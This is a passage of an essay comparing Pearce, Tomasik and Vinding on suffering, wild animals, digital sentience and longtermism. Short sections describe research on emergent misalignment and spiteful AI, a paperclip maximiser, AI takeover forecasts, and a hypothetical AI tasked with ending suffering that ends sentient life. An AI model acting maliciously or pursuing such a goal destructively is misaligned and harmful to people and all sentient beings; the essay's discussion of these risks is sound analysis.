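This evidence is thin, because the studies are about how painful experiences affect people, not how people with a naturally high hedonic set-point treat others. Cameron is much closer to what Pearce has in mind, and she is reportedly vegan and exceptionally kind. Vinding grants that her case disproves the claim that empathy requires pain. Pearce also hopes to engineer kindness, and has suggested using gene drives to make "super-niceness a genetically winning strategy".

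Vinding also dislikes stating the goal as "abolishing" suffering. People tend to care more about helping 10 individuals out of 10 than 10 out of 100, although the benefit is the same. So ending all suffering on Earth can seem more worthwhile than preventing much more suffering elsewhere but leaving some behind. He would rather aim to minimise suffering in expectation, which would mean abolishing it if that turned out to be the best way. Pearce once suggested that if we had abolished suffering and were absolutely sure we could do nothing more about it anywhere, we should perhaps forget that it ever existed. Vinding thinks we could never be that sure. He also points out that abolishing all suffering strikes many people as risky, while few would object to reducing the most intense kinds.

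Vinding does admit that many people find merely reducing suffering too bleak a goal to work for, and that Pearce's hopeful vision helped him gradually accept that goal. He would keep abolition as one message among several. He thinks advocating it is probably much better than the vast majority of things people could do, though he denies it is among the very best.

### Fewer wild animals or happier ones?

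Tomasik puts considerable effort into helping wild animals in the near term, partly because he finds it emotionally satisfying, but he and Pearce want very different things for those animals.

Pearce would keep most species but change what their members feel. He proposes using gene drives to spread benign versions of *SCN9A*, a gene that affects sensitivity to pain, across the tree of life. Gene drives work fastest in small animals that breed quickly, so he thinks helping fish or rodents could be easier and cheaper than helping elephants or humans. He suggests that cats could eat "catnip-laced in vitro mincemeat" instead of hunting. But he would "retire" some species altogether, such as *Anopheles* mosquitoes, which carry malaria.

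Tomasik would prefer fewer animals, above all fewer invertebrates. He wants researchers to find out which human activities reduce their numbers, and activists to then encourage those activities. This could mean less conservation and rewilding and more economic development. One of his examples is palm-oil production, which destroys rainforest but reduces poverty, though he isn't certain of its net effect on insects. He tentatively guesses that humans have already inadvertently cut the total suffering on Earth by about 10% by shrinking wild populations.

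Tomasik considers his plan more realistic because people already clear land for their own benefit, so nobody has to care about insects for it to work. Pearce argues that gene drives "massively amplify the effects of weak human benevolence at minimal cost", which would mean that a little benevolence is enough. But Tomasik points out that people are still debating whether to use gene drives against mosquitoes, even though this could save huge numbers of human lives. He finds it almost unimaginable that they would accept the same risks on a far larger scale for the sake of insects. Pearce doesn't really dispute this. He says in his HedWeb posts that gene drives are too powerful to use for now and that humans aren't ethically ready for them. He also quotes Kevin Esvelt, a pioneer of the technology, who calls them "an experiment where if you screw up, it affects the whole world".

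Another objection to Tomasik's plan is that removing animals also removes whatever happiness they would have had. *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that nobody can show that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life. If a zebra lives pleasantly for 25 years and then takes six minutes to die when lions catch it, each of those minutes would have to be about 2.2 million times as bad as an average minute of its life was good for the death to outweigh the rest. Zebras also go hungry and live in fear, but they presumably enjoy grazing and the company of the herd, and the lions enjoy the meal. Two people with the same biological knowledge could disagree about the balance, and no measurement would settle it.

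A zebra is a poor test of Tomasik's case, though, because most wild animals are small and die young. The contributor accuses him of a "bait and switch", arguing that it is easy to believe a zebra suffers, while animals with thousands of offspring may survive well enough through automatic responses and have little capacity to feel. That is possible, but it is as hard to prove as the claim the contributor is attacking, and there are so many insects that even faint suffering could add up.

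Tomasik replied that there is no objective fact about how intense an experience is or how pleasures compare with pains. Someone could count how often neurons fire in particular parts of the brain, for example, but choosing that measure would be a moral decision. The contributor answered that, in that case, Tomasik can't present his original claim that nature contains more suffering than happiness as a fact.

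The contributor seems right about this, but Tomasik can drop the factual claim and keep his plan. He gives extreme suffering near-absolute priority, so he would have reason to want fewer insects even if most of them enjoyed most of their lives, as long as some suffered terribly. People who give happiness equal weight would need to know the balance of happiness and suffering before supporting him. Pearce doesn't need to know it, because he proposes to remove the suffering and leave most of the animals.

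### What the two centres work on

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which Tomasik helped to found, now concentrates on AI. In 2025 its empirical researchers studied "personas", the bundles of character traits that language models can take on, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). They contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, where a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious much more generally. They also led work on inoculation prompting, a simple technique for preventing this, and investigated whether training AI on zero-sum games makes it spiteful.

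The Center on Long-Term Risk singles out spite, sadism and punitiveness as traits to watch for. A powerful system with any of them might cause suffering on purpose, so this research fits Tomasik's advice to improve the values of our machine descendants.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's more theoretical work is on safe Pareto improvements in how AI systems bargain. It favours these because they could make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. In 2025 its researchers began drafting policies on this to propose to AI companies. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes how they continued both lines of work in the first half of that year. They also study when such efforts might backfire. This bears on the weakest assumption in the worst-case argument, which is that people today can make terrible futures less likely.

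The Center for Reducing Suffering does more of what Vinding recommends, which is to persuade people to care about suffering and train those who already do. For 2026, it planned to run another introductory fellowship on s-risks, do new research on suffering-focused ethics, and publish Vinding's book *Compassionate Purpose*.

By December 2026 it was also turning to policy. It plans to start a working group on s-risks and AI governance in January 2027, and is trying to raise $100,000 to hire up to two researchers in AI or space governance. The announcement appears alongside the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essay contest* on space expansion and future suffering. Neither centre includes genetic engineering or mood-improving drugs among these priorities.

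## What does Pearce dispute about digital minds and the long-term future?

Pearce believes that a digital computer will never feel anything, however intelligent it becomes. If he is right, the suffering machines that worry Tomasik cannot exist, and neither can the happy digital civilisations that some longtermists hope for.

### Why Pearce thinks computers cannot suffer

His argument is about phenomenal binding, the joining of many separate processes into one experience had by one subject. When you watch a football match, different groups of brain cells handle colour, shape and movement, but you see whole players running across one pitch. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, Pearce points to people who partly lose this ability. Someone with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and someone with akinetopsia cannot see movement. A grazing animal with both conditions would be easy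 prey for lions, so he concludes that binding is real and very useful.

Pearce then argues that separate parts don't become a single subject just by exchanging signals. If every American felt a pinprick at the same moment, while all signalling to one another at enormous speed, there would be hundreds of millions of small pains, but the country itself wouldn't be in agony. Faster or more complicated signalling wouldn't change this.

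The unity of the mind is puzzling because textbooks describe the brain as about 86 billion cells with gaps between them, which makes it rather like the United States, a collection of separate people. The cells that register an object's features may fire in synchrony, but that doesn't explain the unity, since Americans can act in synchrony too. Pearce also refuses to say that unity simply appears once a system is complex enough, because he is a physicalist and thinks that everything about the mind must follow from physics.

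Pearce therefore looks for a physical state that is a single thing rather than a collection, and settles on quantum superposition. A system in superposition is in a weighted combination of several possible states, and physicists treat that combination as a single state of the whole system. Pearce proposes that the neurons registering an object's colour, shape and motion briefly share one superposition, and that this shared state is the experience of seeing the object.

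He argues that digital computers cannot do the same because they work only if every bit is either a 0 or a 1 and stays separate from the others. He suspects that all physical stuff is intrinsically made of experience, so he is willing to imagine each bit as a speck of experience. Running the program would still produce only a heap of specks, which he calls a "micro-experiential zombie". A computer made of carbon would fail in the same way. By contrast, in posts on HedWeb, Pearce (2026) credits the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans* with a mind.

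The American example is persuasive, but it relies on intuition. Someone who knew brains only as 86 billion separate cells might be just as sure that those cells don't form a mind, and would be wrong. Pearce needs a physical difference between a brain and a country, so his argument is only as strong as his quantum proposal or any replacement for it.

It is also unclear whether suffering requires unified consciousness. Pearce told Joy, "No binding = no mind = no pleasure-pain axis." But if a computer might contain specks of experience, he needs to explain why none of them could be painful. In a blog post, *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether we should expect conscious AI to be unified, since unity may be peculiar to minds like ours.

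### Could a brain use quantum superpositions?

The main physical objection is that superpositions don't last in a warm, wet brain. Particles that bump into a system carry away information about its state, and the superposition quickly stops having any observable effect, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated how fast this happens in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999). If a neuron is in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions are in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell. Collisions with other ions or water molecules destroy the superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

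Tegmark also considered microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells where the physicist Roger Penrose thinks quantum computation takes place. He estimated that superpositions there last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thought and speech take between a hundredth of a second and a second, more than ten billion times longer. Even in the smallest imaginable neuron, with a single ion crossing its wall, a superposition would last only 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a sceptical review by physicists, calls Tegmark's estimates conservative and agrees that such states vanish far too soon to affect thinking.

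Pearce accepts the figures but rejects the conclusion. He proposes that a mind is a succession of superpositions, somewhere between 10¹³ and 10²⁰ a second, and compares them to the frames of a film, which looks continuous at 24 frames a second.

A film looks continuous because the viewer's visual system is slower than the projector. Pearce's theory has no separate viewer, and he admits the comparison can mislead. He also has to explain how each frame gets the right content. In 10⁻²⁰ seconds light travels about three trillionths of a metre, much less than the width of an atom, so no signal could pass between two neurons during a frame that short. Pearce suggests that a kind of natural selection favours superpositions that resist decoherence and track the animal's surroundings, but says nobody has worked out the mechanism.

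One merit of his theory is that an experiment could refute it. He would train living neurons in a dish to recognise various inputs, and use ordinary scanning to identify which neurons fire together for each one. Then he would look for interference, the wave-like pattern that reveals a superposition, on timescales below 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. He predicts that the interference will involve exactly the neurons that fire together. He would be wrong if there were no interference, or if it involved neurons unrelated to the input, since the superpositions would then be just noise.

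Nobody can run this experiment yet. Pearce's paper mentions interference experiments with molecules of 60 or 70 carbon atoms, but neurons are vastly larger, and experimenters cannot cool living ones enough to slow decoherence. A perfect match would be astonishing, but it wouldn't prove that superpositions unify experience, because neurons in a dish cannot report what they experience, if anything.

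A negative result would matter more for ethics. It would suggest that brains bind experience without quantum superpositions, so Pearce could no longer argue that being classical prevents computers from doing the same. He told Joy that if classical computers can support minds, the abolitionist project "would be transformed".

### How Vinding and Tomasik reply

Vinding finds much of this convincing. In 2021 he questioned Pearce about it in *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*. He thought it highly counterintuitive that lighthouses exchanging signals across hundreds of kilometres could form a mind. But he suggested that a person could agree that a unified mind needs a unified physical state without agreeing that it requires quantum coherence, and asked why synchronised electromagnetic fields, for instance, would not be enough. Such a person could still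 doubt that today's computers feel anything, because their architecture is so different from a brain's. Since Vinding shares this much of Pearce's doubt, disagreement about digital minds can hardly explain why the two set different priorities.

Pearce and Vinding both think that some artificial systems could suffer. Pearce thinks this of networks grown from living neurons, and he calls the development of "mini-brains" reckless. He doubts that a quantum computer made of inorganic material would feel pleasure or pain, even if it had a unified mind. Vinding pointed out that pain has been so useful in evolution that it might be useful to future machines too. Pearce saw no more reason to expect such machines to feel pain than to experience the taste of garlic, but he called this an intuition, not a rigorous argument.

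Tomasik rejects Pearce's view. In their 2018 conversation for the Future of Life Institute, he said that digital computers can do processing that is functionally similar enough to the brain's. He also has an expected-value argument for people who disagree with him about that. Suppose that all future animals together will suffer 1 unit, and that future machines will suffer 1,000 units if computers can feel. Someone who gives digital sentience a 1% chance should expect 10 units of suffering from machines, ten times as much as from animals. Animals would account for more of the expected suffering only if the chance were below 0.1%.

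These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones. The same reasoning would let almost any far-fetched possibility dominate if someone imagined enough victims. Pearce can resist this reasoning if his credence in digital minds is low enough, and in his 2026 posts he calls it "exceedingly low".

But he doesn't ask others to share that confidence. In *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology*, his slides for a Berkeley conference on machine consciousness, Pearce (2026) restates his theory unchanged, then says he probably talks nonsense about consciousness, as most people do. He tells the audience to believe him "ONLY if-and-when" the interference experiment vindicates him. Since nobody can run that experiment yet, anyone who follows this advice should treat digital suffering as a real possibility, as Tomasik wants.

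Language models have also challenged Pearce's views on what talk about consciousness shows. In 2018 he said that nobody had the slightest idea how to program a computer to discuss consciousness as humans do. In 2025 he argued that experience must have effects in the mind, because otherwise we couldn't talk about it. Yet in 2026 he wrote that future versions of the AI model Claude may develop a "zombie functional counterpart" of introspection that is richer than ours. If so, a system could talk very well about inner states without having any, and human talk about experience would be weaker evidence that experience does something a computer cannot. Pearce now says he is "very cautious" about setting limits on what unfeeling machines can do, and points out that chess programs beat every human without feeling anything.

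### Can a machine without feelings know that agony is bad?

Pearce's moral realism gives him another reason to care whether machines can feel, because he thinks only a being that can feel can know that agony is objectively bad. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, he said that we can sensibly ask whether almost anything else is bad, but that for someone in agony, its badness isn't an open question. He could imagine people who saw colours inverted, but not a civilisation for which agony was good and pleasure bad. He didn't think masochists were an exception, because they enjoy the release of the body's own opioids.

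Tomasik, who doesn't believe in moral truths, objected that all this depends on how a mind is wired. Pearce had cited mirror-touch synaesthetes, who feel pain when they see someone else hurt, as people who properly perceive another's suffering. Tomasik imagined connecting one person's suffering neurons to another's pleasure neurons, so that the second person would like the first one's pain and want more of it. Pearce answered that such a person would fail to perceive the pain accurately, and that psychopaths fail in a similar way. Tomasik replied that a psychopath may predict other people's behaviour perfectly well and not care.

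Tomasik suspected that they were partly arguing about a definition, and he seems right. If understanding agony includes wanting to stop it, then by definition nobody can understand it and be indifferent. This doesn't show that a mind with all the facts would be moved by them. Tomasik wouldn't be moved by moral truth in any case, and said he would ignore it if it turned out to require torturing squirrels. Pearce worried that his own grand claims about value might be a "disguised autobiography", since pain had been more prominent than pleasure in his life.

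The same disagreement arises over a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Tomasik thinks it would have a sophisticated model of human emotions that was not connected to its motives. Pearce calls such machines "invincibly ignorant". He thinks one could fill the universe with bliss or with misery without understanding what it was doing.

Tomasik's and Pearce's views both imply that people would have to do the hard work of giving an AI human values. Tomasik warns that a superintelligent AI won't find the moral truth on its own, because there isn't any. Pearce thinks there is a moral truth but that a digital computer has no access to it. He told Joy that his moral realism conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But the conflict concerns only minds that can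 feel, so an unfeeling AI could still have any goal.

Pearce and Tomasik disagree more about which values to aim for. Tomasik thinks a reasonable compromise would be "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Tomasik would prefer an AI that followed his own values, but he expects political, economic and military power to settle most of the outcome. Pearce doubts that anyone could reconcile people's wishes even in this idealised form. He would rather use biotechnology to create states of mind far better than any we can have now.

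In 2026 Pearce conceded that if value is a natural feature of the world, the most credible account of it is classical utilitarianism, which he thinks is inconsistent with humanity's long-term survival. He was responding to Elon Musk's suggestion that developers should make AI safe by training it to be truthful and curious. If Pearce is right, an AI that discovered the moral truth could be more dangerous than one that never looked for it. It is also hard to see why, as a realist, he would then remain a negative utilitarian.

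### Will AI take over?

Pearce doesn't expect AI to wipe out all life, an outcome that, by his account, Yudkowsky thinks is more than 99% likely to happen soon. "There will be no zombie putsch or paperclip explosion," Pearce told Joy in May 2025. He said he was sad to disagree with Yudkowsky, since extinction would at least end suffering.

His theory of consciousness gives little support to this prediction. To take control, a machine would need good plans and the means to carry them out, and Pearce's chess example shows that a machine can outplay people without feeling anything. His doubt that AI will improve itself in a runaway explosion is more relevant, but that is a claim about technology, and the binding problem has no bearing on it. By 2026 he was allowing for exceptions, writing that a few AI risks were "so nasty they shouldn't even be committed to print", though he still called most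 "moonshine".

### Pearce on longtermism

In the 2021 essay *David Pearce on Longtermism*, Pearce describes himself as a longtermist "in a sense". Genes outlast the animals that carry them, so editing genes well could spare every later generation from suffering. But he thinks many longtermists are planning for a future that cannot happen. They hope for vast numbers of blissful digital minds, and he expects there to be none. He also thinks other solar systems may be too far away for biological beings to reach.

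He compares these hopes to the beliefs of Tomás de Torquemada, who led the Spanish Inquisition. If hell had been real, torturing people to save them from it might have been justified, but the torture was for nothing. Pearce grants that the comparison is unfair, because longtermists don't want to torment anyone. He fears that they will neglect factory farming, wild animals and depression for the sake of beings who will never exist.

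A longtermist could answer that every cause distracts from every other. Money for treating depression doesn't help farmed animals either, so the charge of distraction is serious only if the distant benefits are unreal or unachievable. Not all of those benefits depend on digital minds. Even if people stayed on Earth and lived ordinary hundred-year lives, humanity might last for hundreds of millions of years, and far more people would live in the future than are alive today. Pearce told Vinding that "aeons" of posthuman biological minds probably lie ahead. His argument rules out the largest estimates of what is at stake, but the stakes remain large without digital minds. A stronger objection would be that nobody knows how to influence such a distant future, and that applies to Pearce's plans as well.

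Pearce also complains that longtermists often don't say which ethical theory they assume. Classical and negative utilitarians can agree that the far future matters most and still disagree about whether human extinction would be bad. Some negative utilitarians would welcome a superhumanly happy civilisation, while others might prefer a physical catastrophe that painlessly ended everything. Pearce adds that classical utilitarians have much richer funders.

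He nevertheless argues that both sides could support ending the biology of suffering, because it would also lower the risk of extinction. He reasons that people who love life don't want to destroy it. Besides people in despair, he has in mind cases such as Hitler's order in March 1945 to destroy Germany and the Cold War slogan "Better Dead Than Red!" He calls this agreement between his own aim and the longtermists' "highly suspect" because it is so convenient, and he says he doesn't trust his judgement or his motives.

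His suspicion seems justified. The argument is most plausible if technology allows a single person to kill everyone, because it would then matter how many people wanted to. But a happy scientist can still let a virus escape from a laboratory, and happy governments can still get into an arms race. Pearce's historical examples also fit badly with his promise that a higher hedonic set-point would leave people's values unchanged, since a Cold Warrior who became much happier but kept the same values might still prefer death to communism.

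Timing is also a problem. If ending suffering takes several centuries, it cannot protect anyone from a catastrophe in this one. Tomasik warns that the research might add to the danger in the meantime. Better treatments for depression could arrive sooner, but people can develop those without re-engineering all of life.

In 2025, Pearce doubted that AI could bring the end of suffering sooner, but in his 2026 posts he asks whether it could help to end suffering this century. He believes AI could design combinations of genes for lifelong well-being, much as the program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. He still fears that social and political obstacles make this utopian. He also asks how likely it is that an AI with the task of ending suffering would end sentient life instead of redesigning it. If that risk is serious, using AI to finish his project as quickly as possible could cause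 the extinction that he says the project would help to prevent.
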